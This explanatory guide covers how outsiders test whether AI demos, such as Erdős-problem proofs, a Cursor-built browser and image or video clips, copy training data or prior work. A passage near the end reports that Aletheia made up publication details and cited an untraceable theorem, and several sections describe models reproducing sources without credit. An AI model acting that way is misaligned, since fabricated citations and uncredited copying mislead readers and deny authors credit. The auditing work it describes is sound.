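# How Outsiders Can Check Whether AI Demos Copy Their Training Data

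## What outsiders can see and what a novelty claim means

AI companies often publish a model's output, such as a proof of an open problem, a working program, a picture or a film clip, as evidence of what the model can do. Such a demo usually carries a novelty claim, a statement or implication that the output was not already in the model's training data or in human work. Training data is the text, images and other material used to set the model's internal parameters. Most developers keep it private, so outsiders have to test novelty claims indirectly. They look for an earlier source, measure how close the output comes to it, or prompt the model and study its answers.

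In 2026, an internal OpenAI model found arrangements of points that disprove a 1946 conjecture in geometry by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He thought that as points are added to a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly the same distance apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*, OpenAI did not release the model's original output. It published a proof that mathematicians had rewritten, along with a rewritten summary of the model's chain of thought (the working text that a model generates before its answer). Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist at Leiden University who studies computing, objected that the company had disclosed nothing about its prompts, training data or computing resources. Any competent mathematician can check that the proof is correct, but judging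 whether it is new, and in what sense, takes other evidence.

### Four questions

Arguments over a case like this one tend to run four questions together.

1. Was a source in the training data? The developer's files hold the answer, even if no outsider can look it up.
2. Does the output copy the source? Anyone who has both works can compare them.
3. Could the model have succeeded without the source? This concerns a training run that never took place: the same model, minus one item. If the answer is yes, the model is capable of generalization, meaning that it can produce a correct or fitting output for a case outside its training data by applying what it learned from other cases.
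4. Has any human done this before? The answer lies in the record of human work and would be the same if the model had never existed.

The answers to these questions can differ for the same result. The solution to a common textbook exercise probably appears in the training data many times, and the model's answer may match one of those copies line by line, yet the model might well have solved the exercise from similar ones. If a model proves a theorem from a doctoral thesis that no crawler ever reached, the model has generalized, but a lab that announces the theorem as new to mathematics is still wrong. OpenAI's October 2025 claim that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems failed on the fourth question alone, because the solutions were already in the literature.

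Will Sawin, a Princeton mathematician who contributed to a companion paper, answered no to the fourth question for the 2026 result. He said that, as far as mathematicians can tell, humans had not come up with the idea, but added, "This is not an idea that humans couldn't have come up with." If he is right that the idea was new, no earlier source exists for the whole proof, and the first two questions apply only to its ingredients.

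### From copy to new idea

"New" can refer to different degrees of novelty, and Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many prime numbers can illustrate each one. Euclid proved it by showing that if you multiply together the primes in any finite list and add one, the result has a prime factor that is missing from the list.

- A verbatim copy is a textbook's wording of this proof, character for character.
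- A near-copy reproduces one existing work with only small changes. Here it would be the textbook's proof with the letter p changed to q and a sentence or two reworded.
- A known method applied to a new case would be Euclid's trick, slightly adjusted, used to show that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.
- A recombination of known ideas is what Hillel Furstenberg produced in 1955, when he proved Euclid's theorem with the basic notions of topology. The theorem and the topology were both old, and nobody had joined them in that way.
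- A new idea is a step that earlier work does not contain even in pieces, like the thought of multiplying the list and adding one when somebody first had it.

Software that measures similarity can identify copies and near-copies. Beyond that, people who know the field have to judge, and they may disagree, since almost any idea looks like a recombination if it is broken into small enough parts. The unit distance proof is probably a recombination. It applies algebraic number theory to a question about points in the plane, and the companion paper's explanation is that the model drew on several fields while most mathematicians specialize in one. Sawin then used the same approach to find an even better arrangement, and he and his colleagues applied similar techniques to another Erdős problem, the sum-product conjecture. Here humans were applying a known method to a new case.

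### Three routes from a source to a demo

Copied material can get into a demo from the model's weights, from a search while the model runs, or from the person who wrote the prompt. A test that rules out one of these routes does not rule out the others.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, determine a probability for every possible next token given the text so far. A decoding rule picks one token, and the process repeats. A model has memorized a training item if it has stored that specific item, which shows when it gives the item a much higher probability than comparable items it never saw. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, describe an extreme case. They prompted Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download, with "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" and always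 took the most probable next token. The model produced effectively the whole text of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Most of the differences between the output and their reference copy, the British edition, were in formatting or in American versus British spelling. An auditor who compares an output with the wrong edition may therefore mistake a verbatim copy for a near-copy.

Nobody can find such an item by inspecting the weights. Lemley and Cooper point out that the people who train models typically do not know which data a model retains, or where, so the companies are not hiding this information.

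A model with access to a search engine, a file store or a code repository can retrieve a source while it works, even if that source was never in the training data. If a developer says that a problem appeared after training ended, that rules out copying from memory, but not copying from a retrieved source, unless the model also ran without such tools.

The person writing the prompt can also supply the source, by pasting in a paper, sketching the decisive step or attaching a reference picture. The published proof or clip may show no trace of this, so Ochigame's complaint about undisclosed prompts matters as much as his complaint about data.

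Material can also pass from one route to another. OpenAI states in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) that it may train on interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings and opt-outs. A draft that a researcher pastes into a chat this year could thus end up in a later model's weights. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.5 on text that its earlier models generated, so a source might reach GPT-5.5 as an earlier model's paraphrase.

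### Levels of access

The tests an outsider can run depend on their access. The table lists levels of access from least to most. Each row adds to the ones above it, except that a lab may cooperate without sharing its weights.

| Access | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Published output only | Searching for an earlier source; measuring similarity to it; checking a file for a watermark (a hidden statistical signal in generated content) or for content credentials (signed records of how someone made and edited the file) |
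| Query access: sending prompts and reading answers | Extraction, which means getting a model to output an item it has memorized; fresh and altered tasks |
| Token probabilities | Measuring memorization of a chosen text; membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given item was in the training data |
| Weights | All of these tests with exact probabilities, any decoding rule, repeatable results and no filter in between |
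| Cooperation from the lab | Searching the training data itself; reading prompts and tool logs; retraining without the item |

Outsiders can learn less from querying a product like ChatGPT or Claude than it seems, because the model is only one part of the system. Lemley and Cooper note that prompt processing and output filters may stop the system from returning a text that the model has memorized. A failed attempt at extraction therefore does not show that the model hasn't memorized the text. Outsiders may also be querying a different model from the one that produced the result. OpenAI's unit distance result came from an internal model, and tests on a public model from the same company give only weak evidence about the internal model's training data.

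Only the lab can answer the first of the four questions by looking. Retraining the model without the suspected source would answer the third, but the cost makes this rarely practical for a large model, so auditors use fresh tasks as a substitute.

### What the law makes labs disclose

A European Union law and a California law now require developers to publish some information about their training data, but neither requires an item-by-item list.

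Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content on an official template. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older ones have until 2 August 2027. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a provider gives the size of its data in three broad ranges, names the large public datasets it used, and lists the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, by volume of content (a smaller share for small firms). It does not have to name individual works, and the mandatory sections leave out whatever a model retrieves while running. The Commission's AI Office can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but will not check whether a provider used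 any specific work.

Providers were slow to publish the required summaries of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major provider. The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By then, more summaries were available. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab gave the summaries mostly a C for transparency and a C-minus to D for usefulness. No provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl, a public archive of web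 pages released in dated versions, but didn't say which version they used. The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, includes some models behind image and video demos for which it found no summary, among them Google's Veo 3.1 and two FLUX.2 image models.

OpenAI's filing for GPT-5.5, dated 29 July 2026, shows what outsiders can learn about a model's training data. The company trained the model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, over a billion images and over a million hours of video. It names only one dataset, Common Crawl. Where the template calls for domain names, OpenAI gives categories, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals".

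California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data (*Civil Code section 3111*). The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, the period of collection and any use of synthetic data. The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identified specific datasets in its disclosure. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that a federal judge refused in March to suspend it while the case proceeds. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that an appeals court heard xAI on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, and that the duty to disclose remains in force.

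Suppose a mathematician wants to know whether a set of lecture notes from 2009 was in GPT-5.5's training data. The notes may be in Common Crawl, but OpenAI does not say which version it used, and it filtered and deduplicated the data. A published list of domains would not settle the question, because a page from a listed domain could have been filtered out, and an unlisted domain might have been scraped but fallen outside the top 10% of domains that the list covers. At 5,000 tokens, the notes would make up less than one two-billionth of the training text. The EU rules come closest to helping with a voluntary recommendation that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a given domain.

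### Matched controls and the rank p-value

Since outsiders cannot determine from the documents whether a particular item was in the training data, most of the evidence about a single item is statistical. An auditor computes a score for the item, such as the average probability the model gives to its tokens or the similarity between the item and the model's output. The score alone is weak evidence, because a model will give a high probability to a plain sentence full of common words whether or not that sentence was in its training data.

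The auditor therefore needs matched controls, which are items of the same kind as the one under test that the model cannot have seen in training. For the lecture notes, these might be notes on the same subject, of similar length and style, first written after the developer stopped collecting data. Good controls are hard to find. Newer notes may differ from older ones in topic or phrasing, and the test may detect those differences instead of whether the model trained on the notes. The cutoff date may also be vague. In its GPT-5.5 summary, for example, OpenAI says that "some data" dates from no later than February 2026.

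Controls also let an auditor estimate a test's false-positive rate, which is how often it reports copying or membership when there is none. If 5 of 100 controls score above the auditor's threshold, the estimated rate is 5%.

For a single item, the auditor can skip the threshold and use the item's rank among the controls:

p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high) / (N + 1)

Here N is the number of controls. If the item was not in the training data and the controls match it well, it is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. The p-value is the chance, under these assumptions, that the item would rank at least as high as it did. The 1 in the numerator counts the item itself. Without that 1, an item that beat every control would get p = 0, which no finite set of controls can justify.

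With 99 controls and none scoring as high as the item, p = (1 + 0) / (99 + 1) = 0.01, the lowest value possible with that many controls. If four of the 99 score at least as high as the item, p = 5/100 = 0.05. With 19 controls, the lowest possible p is 0.05. An auditor needs at least 999 controls to be able to report 0.001.

A p-value of 0.01 means that an item not in the training data would rank this high about once in a hundred tries, not that there is a 99% chance the item was in the training data. An auditor who tests 100 passages from a demo, none of which was in the training data, should expect about one of them to reach p = 0.01 by chance. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one such false alarm is 63%. The simplest correction divides the tolerated error by the number of tests. To keep the overall risk at 5% across 100 passages, the auditor can flag a passage only if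 its p-value is 0.0005 or lower, which requires at least 1,999 controls.

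## Searching papers, code and the web for an earlier source

An outsider can disprove a novelty claim by finding the same result in older work, and anyone can then check the match. But the search is slow, and it works much better for disproving novelty than for supporting it.

### How to run the search

The first step is to restate the result in the terms of several fields, because two fields may have different names for the same thing. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from the team's tests of Aletheia, Google DeepMind's agent for mathematical research. Erdős Problem 1089 asks how many points you need in d-dimensional space to guarantee at least n different distances between them. In the plane, three points can all be the same distance apart, at the corners of an equilateral triangle, but four cannot, so you need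 four points to guarantee two different distances. For a fixed n, the number needed grows roughly like d^(n−1)/(n−1)! when d is large.

Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai had published the answer in 1981, as an offhand remark in a paper on "s-distance subsets", which are sets of points with at most s different distances between them. Erdős wanted the smallest number of points that forces n different distances, and the Bannais wanted the largest number that avoids this, so their numbers differ by one. A search for "distinct distances" could easily miss a paper with "s-distance subset" in its title. The auditor should also look for more general theorems, since the new result may be a special case of an old one.

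Next, the auditor searches for exact strings, such as an odd sentence or an unusual constant. Formulas make poor search strings because notation varies. Aletheia's answer to another question, Problem 397, uses the expression 8k² − 8k + 2, which a different author might write as 2(2k − 1)² or, with k shifted by one, as 8k² + 8k + 2. The values are easier to match because they are the same however the formula is written. Here, k = 3, 4 and 5 give 50, 98 and 162. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences can be searched for a run of numbers like this one.

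Search by meaning can find a source that shares no phrase with the output. The software converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It then returns the documents whose lists are closest to the query's. It returns documents even when no source exists, so a person still has to read the results.

Citations can lead to papers that don't turn up in searches. The auditor reads the works the new proof cites and the works those cite, then looks for later papers that cite the same works. For Problem 1089, Aletheia cited a 1983 paper by the Bannais and Dennis Stanton whose title ends in "II", and part one is the 1981 paper that contains the remark.

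Specialists can often tell which earlier work a proof builds on before they have checked every line. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved a weak form of a theorem about playing many copies of a quantum game at once, and in August 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the strong form. Yuen wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he would need time to digest the new proof, but he could already say that it starts where his own paper left off and gets further with techniques "probably known, in some collective fashion," to specialists in other areas. Experts sometimes have to work backwards from the output. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematicians' social network Mathstodon, quotes the number theorist Alvaro Lozano-Robledo, who thought it unfortunate that someone had to "reverse engineer" some examples Claude had found to show that they exploited work by Noam Elkies and others.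 Reviewers can also grade attribution separately. About 30 referees did so for First Proof Project's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), scoring each AI proof on correctness, exposition and attribution.

The last step is to publish and wait, because a public post reaches people the auditor would never think to ask. A reader may point to an older solution within hours, or it may take weeks or longer. Even after a long wait, an older solution may exist that nobody has reported.

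### Exact-match indexes of open training data

Ordinary search engines can't reliably show that a phrase is absent from the web, because they cover only part of it and return only the results they rank highest. For a few models, outsiders can search the training data itself. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data used to train its OLMo models. In 2024, Jiacheng Liu and colleagues at the institute and the University of Washington released infini-gram, a search engine that can handle text collections as large as OLMo's training data.

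Infini-gram relies on a suffix array, which is a list of every position in a text, sorted by the words that start there. Take the text "to be or not to be". In sorted order, its six positions begin:

1. be
2. be or not to be
3. not to be
4. or not to be
5. to be
6. to be or not to be

All the places where a phrase occurs are now next to each other in the list. To count "to be", the program finds the first and last entries that begin with it, here the fifth and sixth, and gets two. It finds each one by repeatedly halving the list, which takes only about 43 steps for a collection of five trillion tokens. The count is exact, so a zero means the phrase occurs nowhere in the collection.

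OLMoTrace, which the institute released in 2025, applies the same search to a whole answer from an OLMo model. It looks for the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps those that are long and made up of rarer words, and shows the user training documents that contain them.

Rare words matter because short strings of common ones match by chance. If words were independent, five tokens that each make up 1% of a text would have a one in 10 billion chance of appearing in a given order at a given position, or about 500 expected matches in five trillion tokens. For ten tokens that each make up 0.1%, the chance would be 10^-30, and even one match would be hard to explain as luck. Real words are not independent, and mathematicians reuse stock phrases such as "suppose, for contradiction, that", so an auditor should run the same search on matched controls.

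Exact matching misses near-copies, because every changed symbol breaks the match into fragments. A match also does not prove that a particular document shaped the answer, because the model may have learned the phrase from other texts.

Outsiders can't search a closed lab's training data, so they have to search an open collection instead. Many open collections draw on Common Crawl, which OpenAI names as a source for GPT-5.5. If infini-gram finds a text in one of them, the text was on the public web, where OpenAI could have collected it. Finding no match is only weak evidence that GPT-5.5 wasn't trained on the text, because the collection is not the data OpenAI used.

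### The ten "open" problems of October 2025

OpenAI's best-known false claim of new results began as praise for a search tool. eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) describes the series of posts. On 12 October 2025 Sebastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 Pro had "solved" Erdős Problem 339 by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. The mathematician Mark Sellke followed up with ten problems that GPT-5 had identified and that were "listed as open", plus partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". He later deleted the post.

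Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers that contained the solutions, and he had not known of them.

The mistake came from the word "open", which Bloom uses for a problem when he has not seen a paper that solves it. Feng and colleagues quote a similar rule of thumb, that at least one professional mathematician has looked online for a published solution and failed to find one. An "open" label on the site therefore means that someone searched for a solution and didn't find one. Bubeck's original post was right that GPT-5 searched better.

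### Google DeepMind's Aletheia study

Two months later, from 2 to 9 December 2025, the team behind Aletheia ran the agent on all 700 problems then marked open on Bloom's list. Aletheia is built on Google's Gemini Deep Think model and includes a verifier that checks draft answers in ordinary mathematical prose. It returned 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the problem's field, cut these to 27. Specialists then vetted those and consulted outside experts when an answer was right but they could not tell whether it was new.

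| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems marked open | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia returned as possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the question that Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5 |

The gap between 63 and 13 comes from the wording of the problems. In 50 cases Aletheia correctly answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. Some statements were missing a condition, either only on the website or in Erdős's own papers too. More often, Aletheia used a valid but unintended meaning of a technical term, because it had not been given the site's conventions.

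Of the 13 remaining answers, five seemed new. In three cases, Aletheia worked out a solution and the team later found an older one. In the other five, Aletheia itself found a solution in the literature. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* counts four new and nine old, and does not explain why its count differs.

To their surprise, the team found that the longest and most arduous step was finding out whether the solutions already existed and whether they answered the intended question. At one point they counted nine solutions as new. Further searching, and then comments from outside experts, reduced the number to five. They did not drop any of the other four because of a mathematical error.

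The five surviving solutions are modest. The solution to Problem 652 follows directly from a known theorem, and the argument for part of Problem 935 is familiar to experts. The team judged that none of the five would make a research paper by itself. The best solves Problem 1051, which asks whether a certain kind of infinite sum is always irrational. Several mathematicians, working with Aletheia and Deep Think, later generalized that solution and wrote a paper about it.

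Problem 397 shows how an old result can escape a search of research papers. It concerns the numbers C(k) that count the ways to choose k things from 2k, so that C(2) = 6, C(3) = 20, C(4) = 70 and C(6) = 924. Can a product of some of these numbers equal a product of different ones in only finitely many ways? Aletheia answered no, with an identity that holds for every k from 3 upwards:

C(k) · C(2k − 2) · C(8k² − 8k + 2) = C(k − 1) · C(2k) · C(8k² − 8k + 1)

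For k = 3 the left side is C(3) · C(4) · C(50) and the right side is C(2) · C(6) · C(49). Since C(50) is 99/25 times C(49), the two sides are equal if 20 × 70 × 99/25 equals 6 × 924. Both equal 5,544.

A combination of GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a tool from the startup Harmonic, later found the same counterexample. The problem then turned out to be a variant of one from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, with essentially the same solution. The match was in a thread on a competition mathematics forum.

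Problem 333 had an even less likely source, Erdős himself. It concerns a set A of whole numbers whose share of the numbers up to N shrinks to zero as N grows. Is there always a set B such that every member of A is a sum of two members of B, while the count of B's members up to N becomes negligible next to √N? Erdős posed this question in print in 1980, but a theorem he had published with Donald Newman in 1977 implies that the answer is no. For almost every choice of n numbers up to N, B needs at least n/log N or √N/2 members, whichever is smaller. With n = N^0.6 and a large N, the smaller is √N/2, which is not negligible next to √N. Combining such choices from larger and larger ranges gives a single set A whose share also shrinks to zero but which has no suitable B.

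Aletheia retraced this argument and cited the 1977 paper in its last line. Early on Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who also co-wrote the DeepMind study, posted a proof of Problem 333 from a different model. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself, but Quanta Magazine reports that another user pointed to the 1977 paper a few hours later. Barreto asked everyone on the site to search the literature harder, "as someone who has fallen for this twice now".

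### "Subconscious plagiarism"

Feng and colleagues call it "subconscious plagiarism" when an AI system reproduces knowledge from its training without crediting the source. The person who publishes the answer may not know there is anyone to credit.

To check for copying, the team read the logs of Aletheia's reasoning for the three rediscovered solutions. For Problem 659, which asks for an arrangement of points with few distinct distances, they confirmed that Aletheia had not opened a 2014 blog post by Adam Sheffer with nearly the same result. The logs record which sources the agent opened while it worked, but not what the model saw in training. In the log for Problem 1089, Aletheia never opens the Bannais' 1981 paper but mentions its 1983 sequel many times, and the team considers subconscious plagiarism very likely. For a strengthened version of Problem 75, another internal model gave essentially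 the same argument as a 1982 paper without citing it, and the team had difficulty telling from the logs whether the model had rediscovered the argument or copied it.

Outsiders usually have much less to read. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts, and the rest came with neither. Yuen found the reasoning document behind the August proof "interesting but opaque".

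Formal proof checking can't show who proved a theorem first. Lean, a programming language for proofs, lets a computer verify that each step follows from the ones before, so a copied proof passes as easily as an original one. All of Aletheia's 50 correct answers to unintended questions could in principle pass such a check.

Lean code can lead an auditor to search for the wrong theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, explains that 290 of the results in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code, and that in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. For example, one paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture in algebra, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. An auditor should search for both statements, because an earlier author may have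 proved only the weaker one.

### Credit for the large results of 2026

When AI systems took on famous problems in 2026, outsiders argued less about whether complete solutions already existed and more about who deserved credit for the ideas used. In August OpenAI announced a result on the soficity problem, which asks whether permutations of finite sets can approximate every group. Scientific American reported that the press release seemed to ignore two recent papers by human mathematicians. The mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio said the papers showed that humans had not been stuck. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in their paper, and he blamed the company's publicity. OpenAI said it met the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. The paper's reference list is a better starting point for an auditor than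 the announcement.

A finding from November carries more weight because experts reached it after checking the proof itself. OpenAI had proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a theory of the force that binds atomic nuclei, exists as a mathematical object. A committee of five, chaired by the physicist David Gross, reviewed the proof's correctness and attribution at OpenAI's request. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited". The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was a bit too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee devised stronger tests of correctness, which the proof passed.

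The finding about credit means that part of the construction came from a human source. It doesn't show how that source reached the proof, because the statement doesn't name the earlier work or specify whether the model encountered it in training or through a search.

The committee kept the proof private during its review, and many people objected. Its members still think a short, fixed delay is useful, since a result can then appear together with an account of what it establishes. But they accept that the physics community should set such a policy, and they released the rest of OpenAI's material without assessing it. Early release helps a source search because more people can recognize an old idea.

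Checking cannot easily keep up with output on this scale. Leech and colleagues report an estimate that each result in the October release took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average. DeepMind's 24-author team, which had 13 solutions to compare with the existing literature, published its study about seven weeks after Aletheia's run.

### Code and Cursor's browser

Software can be easier to audit than a proof, because a project normally declares the outside packages it uses. An auditor reads that list first, then looks for folders of code copied in whole, and then searches public repositories for distinctive comments and error messages. Comparison tools catch near-copies by replacing every variable name with the same placeholder, so renaming alone doesn't hide a match.

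In January 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, showed a web browser of more than three million lines that its agents had written with GPT-5.2 in about a week. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said that the rendering engine, which turns a page's code into what appears on screen, was built from scratch in the language Rust, with a custom engine for running JavaScript. The code was public, so programmers checked its list of packages. They found html5ever and cssparser, which read web pages and style sheets for an existing browser engine called Servo. They also found rquickjs, which connects Rust programs to an existing JavaScript engine called QuickJS.

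An engineer on the project replied that the agents had done far more than combine existing packages and were writing their own JavaScript engine and drawing code. The agents did write a lot of code, but "from scratch" was wrong for the parts that read web pages and style sheets, as anyone could see from the package list in a few minutes. The list does not show whether the code the agents wrote themselves repeats Servo or another browser from memory. To check that, an auditor would have to compare the three million lines with the published source code of existing browsers.

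### How much to trust a hit and a clean search

An earlier source is strong evidence that a result is not new, as long as a careful reading confirms that it predates the output and proves the same thing. Sheffer's 2014 blog post on Problem 659 gave essentially the same result as Aletheia, but it did not cover one of the six arrangements of points that a full solution must exclude. A model's own references need checking too. Aletheia cited a theorem from a 1992 paper that the DeepMind team could not find, and it made up publication details for an unpublished manuscript.

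Finding no earlier source is weaker evidence than finding one. Feng and colleagues counted five of their 13 AI solutions as new, after further checking cut the number from nine. They call their sorting "at best, an upper bound on novelty", so the true number may be lower but is unlikely to be higher. They also find it highly plausible that people had already discovered every AI solution that still lacks a known source, but had not thought it worth publishing.

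These figures come from obscure problems, so forecasters should use them as base rates only for similar problems. A search that finds no earlier solution is stronger evidence that none exists when many people would have noticed one. Nobody connected the remark that answers Problem 1089 to Erdős's question for more than 40 years, because few people had any reason to look. An earlier disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which mathematicians had worked on for decades, would have been much harder to overlook.

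Searches can miss an earlier source, even for a famous problem, when the work is unpublished or sits at a web address nobody checks. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a mathematician whose unfinished draft, related to the Jacobian conjecture, was online from January 2025 without his knowledge. He believes that AI models later ingested it.

The dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result in September 2026 concerned unpublished work. OpenAI had proved that the equations for the motion of fluids can break down. Scientific American reported an allegation by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, that OpenAI took on the proof after learning that he and Levent Alpöge were using a specific method on a related problem. OpenAI denied this. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), Buckmaster dates the pair's key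 results to 15 August. OpenAI says that its agents started on 1 September, after rumours that someone had solved two famous problems, and finished on 5 September. The pair had not published their results by then, so a literature search would not have found them. To judge the allegation, an outsider would need the prompts, the agents' logs and the messages between the people involved.

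## Reverse image and video search

An auditor checking a picture or film clip has no text to look up, so the search has to start from the image itself. Several public search engines accept an image as a query. They often find another copy of the same photograph, but they are much less useful when someone has redrawn the picture, and they cover only a small part of online video.

### Fingerprints and embeddings

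Engines use fingerprints to find copies of a picture and embeddings to find pictures that look like it.

A fingerprint, or perceptual hash, is a short string of bits that describes a picture's broad pattern of light and dark. One simple method shrinks the picture to 64 grey squares, then writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for the others. For example, four squares with brightness 200, 180, 60 and 40, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), have an average of 120, so their fingerprint is 1100. Brightening every square by 20 raises the average to 140 and leaves the fingerprint unchanged. The engine compares two pictures by counting the bits that differ, so it can match files with different sizes, compression or brightness.

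Other changes defeat this method. Mirroring the image changes the four squares to 40, 60, 180 and 200 and the fingerprint to 0011, so every bit is different. Lighting the scene from the other side can have the same effect. Cropping moves each part of the picture into a different square, and redrawing a photograph as a cartoon can change the brightness almost everywhere. More elaborate fingerprints still match after some of these changes, but not after a thorough redrawing.

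Like the text embeddings used to search papers by meaning, image embeddings are numbers produced by a neural network. *Web-Scale Responsive Visual Search at Bing* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) explains how Microsoft trained one such network. People looked at a query picture and two others and chose the one more like the query. Training then adjusted the network until the chosen picture's numbers were closer to the query's than the rejected picture's were, by a set margin. A cartoon based on a photograph of a woman in a red coat on a bridge may have numbers close to the photograph's, because both show the same scene. Many unrelated pictures of women on bridges will also have similar numbers, so someone has to look through them.

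A search engine can't fully compare the query with every image in its index. Bing's index held tens of billions of images in 2018. A coarse comparison cut these to several million, a second one cut those to thousands, and only these got a full comparison. A source that drops out in the first round never appears in the results, however similar it is. Bing also removes duplicates from its results, so the copy an auditor sees may not be the earliest one.

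### What the public tools find

TinEye matches images by their fingerprints. According to its help pages, it finds copies that have been cropped, recoloured, resized or slightly rotated, but not different images of the same person or object. The pages don't list mirroring among these changes, so an auditor should also search with a flipped copy of the picture. TinEye crawls stock photo sites, Wikipedia and Flickr more often than other sites, and typically leaves out social media because most of those sites prohibit indexing.

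Google Lens compares the objects in a picture with other images. According to Google, it may also use words and other data from the page where an image appears. Advanced Web Ranking's *Google Lens*, a guide for marketers, describes separate lists of "Exact matches", which come from fingerprints, and "Visual matches", which come from embeddings. An auditor who looks only at the second list may see hundreds of similar scenes and miss the exact match.

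The best comparison of the engines is several years old. *Abstract Images Have Different Levels of Retrievability Per Reverse Image Search Engine* (Jones and Oyen, 2022) tested Google, Bing, Yandex and Baidu with 380 images from Wikimedia Commons, the picture library behind Wikipedia. Of 99 images filed under the word "photograph", Google returned a list of web pages for 76, and the first result was the right picture for 62, which is 82% of the images with results but 63% of all 99. Yandex returned a list for 94, and the first result was right for 78, which is 79% of all 99. Some lists may be missing because the researchers' software failed to collect them.

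Diagrams were harder to find. Google's first result was right for about a third of them and Yandex's for about half. For every type of image, Bing placed the right picture among its first ten pages less than 21% of the time.

These figures are close to a best case. The images came from a site that all four engines index well, and the researchers changed only their size. They left cropping, rotation and colour changes to later work. There seems to be no published figure for images that a model has restyled or re-lit. The researchers ran the test in June 2022, before Google made Lens its standard image search.

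| Tool | How it matches | Main gaps for an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| TinEye | Fingerprints | Restyled pictures; most social media |
| Google Lens | Fingerprints for exact matches, embeddings for look-alikes | Most frames inside videos |
| Bing | Embeddings for look-alikes, separate features for duplicates | Few pages found for a known picture in 2022 |
| Yandex | Shows both copies and look-alikes; Jones and Oyen could test it only from outside | Diagrams, about half of which it missed |

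These tools can't return a picture from a page their crawlers never visited, from a private archive or from behind a login. Licensed material can be out of reach for the same reason. According to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Again Refuses to Say if It Used Your Content* (2024), some of the training footage for Sora, OpenAI's video generator, came from the stock library Shutterstock under an agreement. A stock site may show the public only a short preview of a clip that a developer received in full.

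### Searching for the source of a clip

No major public engine takes a whole video and returns its source, so auditors break the clip into stills.

1. Split the clip into shots. Software can do this by comparing each frame with the next and marking a cut where the picture changes abruptly. Each shot may have a different source.
2. Choose key frames. Three sharp frames from the start, middle and end of a shot are a reasonable minimum, with more if the camera moves a lot.
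3. Search for each frame in several engines. Then search for its mirror image, and for a crop around the most distinctive object.
4. Search in words as well, using any names, places, events or visible text in the clip.
5. Watch each candidate video and align it with the clip in time.

Step 5 separates a copied sequence from a chance resemblance. If frames at 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds in the clip match frames at 41, 42, 43 and 44 seconds in a film, the gap is always 40 seconds, as expected if the clip follows the film continuously. If the matching film frames are at 40.5, 41, 41.5 and 42 seconds, the clip follows the film at half speed. If they are at 12, 95, 41 and 7 seconds, the two videos probably share only a setting, a logo or an actor.

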